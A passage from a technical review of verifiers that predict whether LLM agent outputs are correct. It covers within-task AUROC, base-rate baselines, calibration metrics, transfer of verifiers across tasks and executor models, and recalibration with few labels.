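The pooled gain was statistically significant for all four versions, but the share of tasks solved stayed at about 20%. A control that learned only to format its confidence correctly reached 0.708. The within-task figure, chosen in advance as the study's main test, did not improve significantly for any version. The agent had mostly learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the within-task figure remained at chance. The reward partly explains this. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step in the group gets a higher reward for lower confidence, so the agent learns the task's success rate but nothing about how the attempts differ.

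Although calibration improved, the trained agents scored little better than a verifier that always predicted the base rate. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs contain many more steps. Always predicting this rate would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. In the first three steps, where the base rate was about 20%, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 from always predicting the base rate. Training also did not help the agent choose which tasks to attempt. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded 36% of the time before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

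In a live test on TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps showed a significant gain of 0.07 on tasks where both the trained and untrained agents had mixed results. But the trained agent's overall within-task AUROC was only 0.506, below the format-only control's 0.517, so the gain can't be attributed to the confidence reward. On WebShop, the live agent succeeded in under 2% of its runs, too few for a within-task comparison.

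The choice of environments may also limit what the results show. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves ALFWorld and WebShop out of its main comparison of confidence methods because failure in them is so easy to recognise that simple self-assessment already did very well with the larger models tested.

### Matching the figure to the decision

A system that keeps the best of several attempts, or checks whether a retry is better than the first try, needs a high within-task AUROC. One that decides which subtasks to send to a stronger model, or how many attempts to allow, can rely on subtask difficulty alone. A system that accepts or rejects single outputs from many different subtasks falls between these two cases. Its scores should reflect difficulty, because outputs from hard subtasks are more likely to be wrong.

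Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that the token probabilities of five reasoning models were better for ranking mathematics and science questions by difficulty than for ranking answers to the same question by correctness. Information about difficulty appeared early in an answer, while the weaker information about correctness appeared mostly near the end. They therefore used the probabilities of early tokens to decide how many answers to generate, and those of late tokens to weight each answer's vote. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an unweighted vote among 256 answers, and generated 82% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens came from using difficulty to set the number of answers, while the benefit of weighting votes varied by model.

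Knowing which tasks are difficult also helps when an agent has too few tokens to attempt them all. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved 162 of 500 software tasks by favouring those that another model had found easy, compared with 53 by taking the tasks in turn. The first method also used each task's average token use, which a new system would have to estimate. In a test on half of the same tasks with a different model, stopping bad runs early helped only when a simulated monitor had a within-task AUROC of at least about 0.84, whereas real early monitors had 0.50 to 0.55.

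A verifier can appear to recognise bad attempts when it is only choosing between tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed a rule that abandoned low-scoring runs and started again. In one setting, the rule solved up to two percentage points more tasks than abandoning the same number of runs at random. They found that picking out the worse attempts at a task contributed at most 0.24 points to this difference in any setting, and the rest came from which tasks the rule restarted.

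A good within-task figure isn't enough to decide whether to act on a verifier's predictions. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower an agent's success rate by five percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how likely a fresh attempt is to succeed.

### What a test report should include

As the example of the verifier that always returned 0.6 shows, a reader can't interpret accuracy, ECE or a Brier score without the base rate p, the share of outputs that are correct. Always predicting p gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), and always guessing the more common label gives an accuracy of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. These baselines are easy to compute and belong beside the verifier's own figures.

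A report of a verifier's performance should also include baselines that never see the output's content. One baseline should use only what is known before the executor starts, such as the subtask's text and type. Another should use only the output's length or the number of steps. When a test has one attempt per task, the gain over the first baseline is the best available evidence that a verifier has learned about the attempt itself and not only the task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* made this comparison on new mathematics problems. A baseline that used facts about the problem and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 signals from the start of the reasoning raised it to 0.85, but the interval for the gain, −0.05 to 0.17, includes zero.

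Within-task AUROC is misleading for a baseline that scores each attempt by the success rate of the task's other attempts. If four of five attempts are correct, each correct one has three successes among the other four, while the incorrect one has four. The baseline therefore ranks the incorrect attempt as most likely to be correct, and its within-task AUROC is zero simply because each attempt is left out of its own score.

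A report should also state whether the split between training and test data put all attempts at a task on the same side. When *GRADE* (2026), a method that represents agent runs as graphs, was tested with such a split, its improvement on one set of software runs was no longer established, and its improvement on another benchmark shrank to about 60% of its former size. Even with this split, a verifier can recognise that a new task is hard, so the within-task figure is still necessary.

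Confidence intervals have to reflect the same grouping. In the four settings that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the correlation between the outcomes of two runs at the same task was 0.71 to 0.82. With a correlation of 0.8, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks tell a developer as much about the average success rate as

1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 122

independent runs, and the true standard error is 2.9 times the one that treats all 1,000 runs as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a ratio of more than three from earlier work on repeated sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is a standard reference for such corrections. A simple remedy is to resample whole tasks when computing an interval. The recorded-run experiments in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* resampled single steps, although all the steps of a run share a label.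 The interval around the 0.850 on WebShop, 0.773 to 0.910, is therefore too narrow, as the study acknowledges.

If the verifier also triggers retries, Sethi asks for the numbers of initial errors, interventions, recoveries and correct outputs made wrong, and for the amount of computation used. The natural comparison is a system that uses the same amount of computation for extra attempts and a majority vote, because those alone produced most of the improvement in Sethi's tests.

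A within-task figure should come with the number of tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, because only those tasks count towards it. The live ALFWorld test used 128 tasks, but the untrained agent had mixed results on only 20 of them, and the comparisons with its trained versions used seven to 13 tasks.

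## Transfer to new tasks

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to train a verifier on tasks that already have them and use it on tasks that don't. This is task transfer: the executor stays the same, but its outputs now come from a kind of task that was missing from the verifier's training data. If a verifier learned from duck-egg arithmetic and now scores searches for news articles, three things can change:

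- The base rate changes if the executor gets 90% of the subtractions right but only 30% of the searches.
- The range of the features changes if a search takes 30 steps, while no training example took more than five.
- The meaning of a feature changes if good searches can return different articles, so that low agreement between attempts no longer points to an error.

All three can happen at once, but they do different kinds of damage.

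### The same ranking with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a verifier gives every output a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the old and new tasks differ only in their base rate of correct outputs. On both tasks, 80% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect outputs score 0.8.

| | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs out of 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that score 0.8 | 400 | 80 |
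| Incorrect outputs that score 0.8 | 100 | 180 |
| Success rate of outputs that score 0.8 | 80% | 31% |
| Success rate of outputs that score 0.2 | 20% | 2.7% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The verifier ranks outputs as well as before, but when a system accepts every output scored 0.8, fewer than one in three are now correct, rather than the expected four in five.

If nothing else has changed, the developer can repair the probabilities exactly:

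new odds = old odds × (odds of success on the new task ÷ odds of success on the old task),

where odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Here the odds fell from 1 to 1/9. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 4/9, or a probability of 0.31.

In practice, something besides the success rate has usually changed. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied this correction, using each agent's true success rate, to a predictor of success and failure in software runs. The study tested the predictor on a new agent rather than a new task. The average overconfidence of the failure predictions fell from 0.106 to 0.042, so about 40% of the overconfidence had some other cause.

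### Features out of range or with a new meaning

A logistic regression extrapolates the effect of run length beyond its training data. If it learned from runs of one to five steps to subtract 0.1 from the log-odds of success for each step, it subtracts 0.3 for a three-step run and 3 for a 30-step run. The predicted odds of success are then about 15 times lower for the longer run, though nothing in the training data shows that 30-step runs are that bad. A random forest makes the opposite error and treats a 30-step run like a five-step one.

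A change in what a verifier's scores mean is harder to notice than a change in the scores themselves. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an example in which half of all outputs score 0.25 and half score 0.75. On the old task, the scores match the success rates. On the new task, outputs that score 0.75 succeed 25% of the time and those that score 0.25 succeed 75% of the time. The distribution of scores and the overall success rate of 50% are the same on both tasks, but every score on the new task is off by 0.5. The paper also proves that no procedure can guarantee calibration from unlabelled outputs of the new task without assuming something about how the tasks are related.

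Linear probes, which score an output by how far its hidden state lies along a learned direction, can fail on new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets and found that most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A probe worked on a new task only if its direction was similar to the one learned from that task, and training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem. More data from the original task may not help either. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions stayed near chance on GSM8K no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on.

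A direction learned on one task can lower accuracy on another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used a direction learned from science questions to choose between answers. For Qwen and Gemma models, this raised accuracy on world history by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, it lowered the accuracy of all three models tested by 11.0 to 26.7 points.

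Simpler signals can also become less reliable on new tasks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that adjusts token probabilities to match how often repeated answers agree. The method was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did worse than the unadjusted token probabilities on new mathematics sets.

### An agent's confidence in 48 numbers

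*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tests transfer between every pair of eight benchmarks. The agent solves problems by writing Python code, which can call tools such as a web search. The verifier, called a calibrator, predicts whether the agent's final answer is correct. The method could also score subtasks, because an executor that works through a subtask in several steps leaves the same kind of step-by-step record.

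Three of the eight benchmarks mainly test factual knowledge (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four test difficult reasoning (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam), and GAIA has open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. There were 165 runs for GAIA, 448 for GPQA and 500 for each of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

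The features come only from the token probabilities and the length of the run.

| Family | Number of features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes between steps and between tokens |
| Position | 14 | Confidence in the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | The average and variation of several measures across steps |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and the number of tokens in them |

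Suppose the average token probability in a three-step run is 0.90, then 0.70, then 0.95. The changes between steps are −0.20 and +0.25, so the dynamics features include a mean change of 0.025, a largest drop of 0.20 and an overall rise of 0.05. The position features include the first and last values, 0.90 and 0.95. A verifier that used only the last step would not detect the drop at the second step.

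By the published definitions, four of the 48 features repeat another feature under a different name, and two more are each the difference between two others, so a linear model has at most 42 separate inputs. "Attention entropy", whose average across steps has one of the largest weights, is computed from token confidence, not attention. It divides each token's confidence by the total for the step and takes the entropy of the result. If the tokens have similar confidence, this is close to the natural logarithm of their number, which is 4.6 for a step of 100 tokens and 6.9 for a step of 1,000. The feature therefore mostly measures step length, which is one of the first things to change on a new kind of task.

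The verifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights:

minimise average log loss + λ × Σ |wⱼ|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, called the lasso, reduces many weights to exactly zero. On average the verifier kept 4.8 features for GAIA and 23.4 for GPQA. A second version penalises squared weights, keeps all 48 features and was less accurate on most measures. The figures below are for the lasso version unless stated otherwise.

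Some evidence supports using such a simple model. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 runs, Zhang and colleagues compared logistic regression with two neural networks that read the raw token probabilities, and with a small neural network, a Gaussian process and boosted decision trees that used the 48 features. Logistic regression had the lowest average error, and its results varied much less between samples. Agents are slow and costly to run, so a few hundred runs is a realistic number, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and doesn't show which model would perform best with thousands of examples.

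When trained and tested on the same benchmark, the verifier also beat simpler scores. On GPQA, its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.649 for the average token probability over the whole run. The largest difference was on HLE, where its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.436 for the last step's token probability after temperature scaling.

That comparison is misleading because temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a constant, which can pull 0.9 down towards 0.5 but never below it. The Brier scores imply that the agent solved only about 10% of the HLE problems, so no temperature could have brought such confident scores close to the actual success rate, while a logistic regression can do so by adjusting only its intercept. A verifier that always returned 0.1 would have an ECE near zero here, like the one that always returned 0.6, and its Brier score would be about 0.09, the same as the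 trained verifier's. When nearly every attempt fails, a low ECE shows little more than that the verifier has learned to give low scores. The trained verifier's modest AUROC of 0.644 is better evidence that it learned something about individual runs.

### From one benchmark to another

For the transfer tests, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The next table shows six of the results for an agent running on GPT-4.1. "Direct" means a verifier trained on the test benchmark itself.

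| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | Direct ECE | AUROC | Direct AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| HLE | MATH500 | 0.748 | 0.048 | 0.698 | 0.816 |
| GPQA | GAIA | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.537 | 0.686 |

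A verifier trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA directly. In both tasks, the agent looks up facts and combines them into a short answer, and the features had similar distributions. MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA have less in common, but Zhang and colleagues note that both ask for a brief answer from a few options, so the form of the answer may matter as much for transfer as the subject.

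The move from MMLU-Pro to HLE resembles the invented example of a changed base rate. The verifier ranked outputs just as well as before, but its probabilities became useless. Judging from the Brier scores, the agent solved roughly 85% of MMLU-Pro, and the verifier's average estimate on HLE was around 0.6. The features reflected some of HLE's extra difficulty, but not nearly enough to bring the estimates down to its 10% success rate. In the move from HLE to MATH500, the verifier underestimated the agent's success because it had been trained almost entirely on failures.

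The opposite happened when a verifier trained on GPQA was tested on GAIA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower than that of a verifier trained directly on GAIA, but it could barely tell successful runs from failed ones. This can happen when two benchmarks have similar success rates, even if the features have lost most of their predictive value.

Averaged over all 56 combinations, transfer raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.241 and lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.661. Only five of the 56 transferred verifiers had a lower ECE than the directly trained one. Transferred verifiers could usually still rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, though less accurately, but their probabilities were usually no longer reliable. Because each task was run only once, the remaining AUROC may come from recognising hard tasks rather than telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

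### The general calibrator

Zhang and colleagues trained a single verifier, the General Agent Calibrator, on 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. They describe it as a possible "universal reliability layer" for agents.

| Trained on | ECE on GAIA | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven other benchmarks | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| MMLU-Pro only | 0.204 | 0.262 | 0.679 |
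| GPQA only | 0.134 | 0.277 | 0.537 |

The evidence for the claim is the ECE of 0.118, the lowest for GAIA when the agent ran on GPT-4.1. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, a verifier trained on GPQA alone had an ECE of 0.048. This evidence is weak because GAIA has only 165 tasks. With ten equal bins, each would hold about 16 runs, and even a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance, so a difference of 0.024 could easily be noise.

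The verifier trained on GAIA did better on the other two measures, although it learned from at most 132 runs. The general calibrator's Brier score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.250 that comes from always answering 0.5, and the version that keeps all 48 features scored exactly 0.250. The general calibrator also ranked runs slightly worse than the verifier trained on MMLU-Pro alone, so training on six more benchmarks didn't improve its ranking.

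A likely reason is that a verifier trained on pooled data can score well by learning to tell the benchmarks apart. On the seven benchmarks together, a verifier with all 48 features had an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any one of them, and the five length features alone reached 0.783. Many of the pairs used to calculate these figures consist of a failed HLE run and a successful MATH500 run. A verifier can order them correctly by recognising which benchmark each run resembles, but that doesn't help it compare two GAIA runs.

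Pooling protects against an unlucky choice of training task. For the GPT-4.1 agent, verifiers trained on a single other benchmark had an ECE on GAIA ranging from 0.134 to 0.327, and a developer without GAIA labels couldn't have known which to pick. The general calibrator is a reasonable starting point in that situation, but the results don't support using its scores on a new task without checking them.

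### Programs from another benchmark

A trained signal can also lose its advantage over an untrained one when it is transferred to new tasks. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models generate up to ten programs per problem and then classify each as correct or not. They compared a trained probe with the model's probability of answering "yes", which needs no training. LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

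| Model and signal | LiveCodeBench, trained there | LiveCodeBench, trained on the other | BigCodeBench, trained there | BigCodeBench, trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder, "yes" | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss, "yes" | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.648 |

The probe was slightly better than the probability of "yes" on the benchmark it was trained on. After transfer, it was worse in three of four cases and about equal in the other.

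Changing the programming language reduced the probes' performance similarly. When Campos and colleagues trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another, the AUROC of gpt-oss's probe fell from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as the 0.691 for "yes". Qwen's probe fell from 0.878 to 0.790, and its small remaining lead over "yes" was no longer statistically significant. When they compared only programs for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 after the change of language, so most of what transferred was an ability to recognise hard problems.

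Methods trained to predict whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict was right transferred even worse. For Qwen, all three trained methods fell below chance when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. One of them, a probe restricted to six directions in the hidden state that control the model's answer, transferred better across programming languages than an ordinary probe (AUROC 0.728 versus 0.668), but it had no such advantage with gpt-oss.

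### Reward models on unseen agent tasks

Models that take the whole record of a run as input have produced more encouraging results. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter process reward model on three environments: a web shop, household chores and simple science experiments. The label for each point in a run was the average result of continuations from that point. The paper then used the model to choose the best of five runs in six environments not used in training. The table gives the success rate for Maze and the average percentage of each task completed for the others.

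| Unseen environment | One run | Best of five, untrained judge | Best of five, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a small world) | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

The reward model beat a single run in five environments and an untrained judge of the same size in five. Because it had to choose between attempts at the same task, it can't have succeeded just by recognising easy tasks. The sizes of the gains need cautious interpretation, because BabyAI resembles two of the training environments and the Maze scores are all multiples of four, which suggests only 25 mazes. The untrained judge also achieved most of the gain on Maze. On PDDL, choosing with the reward model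 was worse than taking a single run.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test their transferred verifiers this way, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Xia and colleagues also had far richer inputs, because their model reads what the agent did and what happened next, while the 48 features contain only probabilities and lengths. They needed only a ranking, so their results don't show whether a score of 0.7 means the same thing in a maze as in a web shop.

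Rahman and colleagues got a similar result with Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained to find an agent's first mistake. They trained it on software and terminal runs, then used it to choose between runs on bioinformatics tasks, which raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%. On the kinds of task it had been trained on, the success rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0% for software and from 81.8% to 90.2% for terminal work.

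How a model is trained may affect transfer as much as the data it is trained on. *VerifyMAS* (2026) fine-tuned small language models to explain why a group of agents had failed, then tested them on an independently collected set of runs. Training a model to check one proposed explanation at a time improved its performance on these runs, while training it to predict the failure directly from a run made it perform worse than before training.

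Another option is to use a general-purpose model without training a verifier. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask such a model one yes-or-no question about each step and use the probability of its answer as a score. The same model scored steps in household tasks and web shopping without any step labels. A developer still has to write a question for each environment. The method also standardises the scores before using them to train an agent, so it relies on their relative size rather than their accuracy as probabilities.

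### Recalibration with a few labels

If the ranking has survived, a small labelled sample from the new task can repair the probabilities. Let z be the log-odds of the verifier's score. Two common corrections are

temperature scaling: σ(z ÷ T), and Platt scaling: σ(a × z + b).

Temperature scaling fits one number, T, and Platt scaling fits two. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The correction for a changed base rate is Platt scaling with the slope, *a*, fixed at 1.

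Afrin and Shihab compared these methods on eight small judge models that scored answers in eight domains, from arithmetic to summaries. They fitted each correction either on one domain or on 16 labelled answers from the new domain, then tested it on 24 further answers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
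| Platt scaling, fitted on the old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Base-rate correction, estimated without labels | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new domain worked better than any correction learned in another domain. Its advantage over Platt scaling from the old domain was clearer for stronger judges, whose original scores were better. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling from the old domain raised the Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels lowered it by the same amount. The base-rate correction made predictions worse on average because it assumes that only the base rate has changed, and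 other things nearly always change between real tasks.

The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the uncorrected judges to about 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.250 from always answering 0.5. It mostly removed unjustified confidence, and the AUROC stayed at 0.611.

Temperature scaling is also the wrong choice for a task such as HLE, because it can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. The developer needs to fit Platt scaling, or at least its intercept b, on more than 16 labels. If the executor succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance that 16 outputs include no successes, and an unrestricted fit would then push every estimate towards zero. With 100 labels, the standard error of the success rate is 0.03.

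A verifier can be recalibrated without labels from the new task if that task resembles earlier ones. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) trained a model on many subjects to predict, from a few unlabelled questions, how to adjust a language model's confidence for that subject. On a broad set of exam questions, this method's calibration error for one large model was 16% lower than with temperature scaling. They also warn that overconfidence in mathematics can cancel out underconfidence in history, so a verifier may look calibrated over a mixture of tasks but be miscalibrated on each. A planner with several types of subtask should therefore check calibration on each type separately.

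A check on the new task has to cover the verifier's ranking of outputs, which takes more labels to test than its probabilities do. With 50 labelled outputs, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. Recalibration can't fix a failed ranking, so the developer then has to train a verifier on the new task. That may not take many labels. On GAIA, a verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on at most 132 GAIA runs had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.537 for one trained on GPQA.

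## Transfer to new executors and to real use

The transfer tests so far kept the executor and changed the tasks, but developers also keep the tasks and replace the executor when a better or cheaper model appears. The new model may get the same subtask, such as subtracting 3 from 16, but it has its own writing style, token probabilities and typical mistakes. Whether the old verifier still works depends largely on where the evidence of correctness is. If it is in the output, one verifier could work for every executor, but if it is inside the executor, each new executor needs a new verifier.

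### The case for building a verifier around its executor

The argument for a separate verifier per executor has three premises:

1. As it works, an executor computes private information about whether its output is correct, meaning information that the output itself doesn't show.
2. A verifier can read this information, for example from token probabilities or hidden states.
3. An outside model that receives only the subtask and the output can't get equally good information some other way.

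In the duck-egg subtraction, the executor that wrote 12 had given the digit 2 a probability of only 0.20. This probability is private because it can't be inferred from the text, though a developer can read it. But an outside model can check the answer without it by subtracting 3 from 16. The argument is more convincing when the executor has to recall a fact, such as the year a company was founded. The executor's computation may differ between recalling the year and guessing it, but an outside model that has not learned the year receives the same four digits either way.

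One way to test the argument is to have two models predict their own correctness and each other's. If private information matters, each model should predict the correctness of its own answers better than the other model does.

### Llama and Qwen predict each other's answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, in responses that averaged about 200 tokens. A judge model with access to the right answers labelled each response as correct or incorrect. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model on about 10,000 labelled responses to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as its score. They also trained versions to predict correctness from the question alone. The table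 gives the AUROC on about 3,500 new questions.

| Whose answers | Predicted by | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama itself did, especially when it could see the answer. Qwen scores higher on this exam (83.5% against 78.3%), so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong.

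The average of the two self-predictions minus the average of the two cross-predictions separates self-knowledge from general ability. Each model is the predictor once in each average, so its general ability cancels out. The difference is about +0.01 with the question only and −0.02 with the answer. Each AUROC in the table has a standard error of about 0.01, so neither result shows an advantage for self-prediction.

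Training might have erased any advantage the models had in judging their own answers, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on five smaller models without training them. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for all five, including Mistral 7B. It predicted whether Mistral's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral itself. Two of the models were worse at predicting the correctness of their own answers than that of any other model's. This fits the earlier finding that judges tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves.

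A verifier's size mattered far more than whether it was judging its own answers. Among trained models from the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter version predicted whether its own answers were correct with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter version predicted whether the smaller model's answers were correct with 83.1% accuracy. On exam questions, an outside model that knows more is a better verifier than the executor.

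### One verifier for eight models

If self-knowledge adds so little, a verifier can learn from the records of many executors. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, giving it the name of the model that wrote each answer. This general verifier was more accurate for all eight models than verifiers trained on each model's answers alone, averaging 82.9% against 80.7%. It was trained on about eight times as many labelled answers as any of the specific verifiers, which may explain part of the gain. Either way, the result means that developers can still get some use from labels on old executors' outputs.

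They then tested the general verifier on two models missing from its training data.

| New executor | Source of the score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Its own probability of "yes" | 68.2% | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Phi-3-mini | Verifier trained on its answers | 78.7% | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Phi-3-mini | General verifier | 80.0% | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | Its own probability of "yes" | 87.0% | 0.861 | 0.074 |
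| Qwen3 32B | Verifier trained on its answers | 87.3% | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 32B | General verifier | 87.1% | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The general verifier matched or beat verifiers built for these two executors, even though it had seen no answers from either executor. But neither executor is a hard test of transfer. Phi-3-mini comes from a new family but is small, and Qwen3 32B is a larger model from the same family as the verifier and one of the training executors. For Qwen3 32B, the general verifier ranked answers only slightly better than the executor's own probability of "yes". The test doesn't show how well the verifier works on an executor that is much stronger than it and comes from an unfamiliar family.

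Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to find out what the verifiers relied on. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the general verifier's accuracy by 7 percentage points and a specific verifier's by 4. Adding the rest of the response raised both further. They attribute this last gain to wording, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". Wording may well help, but the full response also contains the executor's reasoning, which a verifier can check for mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The distinction matters for transfer because a calculation error is a mistake whichever model makes it, but "I believe" may signal doubt in one model and be a habit in another.

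The executor's name contributed less. In a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

Changing the dataset hurt the verifier more than changing the executor did. The general verifier trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a verifier trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031 and raised its accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, matching the accuracy of the verifier trained on TriviaQA. The datasets had roughly 14,000 answers each, so 5% is about 700 labels, which is more than many agent developers have for a whole task.

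### Hidden states and long runs

These tests may miss private information that could support the argument. They cover only single short answers and measure a model's self-knowledge by the probability it assigns to "yes". An agent's run may be a hundred times longer, and its hidden states might contain evidence that a yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect.

On short tasks, the yes-or-no probabilities capture most of the evidence in the hidden states. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were false. Its preference for "yes" over "no" still tended to be stronger for true conclusions, and separated them from false ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on its hidden states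 reached 0.964. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead shrank to 0.008. The probe had a larger advantage in a task about following directions on a grid, where it scored 0.70 on short paths and the yes-or-no preference scored 0.59.

Villuri and colleagues gave the models ready-made conclusions, so their experiment tests how to read a model's evidence but doesn't test whether the evidence is available only to that model. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, judged the same conclusions with an AUROC of 0.990, better than the probe on the small model.

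Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked directly for private information in hidden states. They used probes to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer a question correctly. One probe read the answering model's hidden state, and others read the hidden states of different models given the same question. Over full test sets, the probe on the model's own hidden state had no consistent advantage.

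Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage of a model's own probe over probes on other models. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that predicts Gemma's success also mostly predicts Llama's. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own probe did better for factual questions but not for mathematics. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the outside models, its lead on the factual questions was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. This fits the idea that models differ in which facts they remember, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a calculation from the problem itself.

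The lead overstates how much private information helps a verifier. On questions where the two models disagree, any sign that the outside model will succeed is by definition a sign that the executor will fail, so selecting these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The result is decent evidence that private information exists, but a verifier has to score every output, and the advantage disappeared over all outputs. The probes also read the model before it had written anything, whereas a verifier would normally have a finished output to read.

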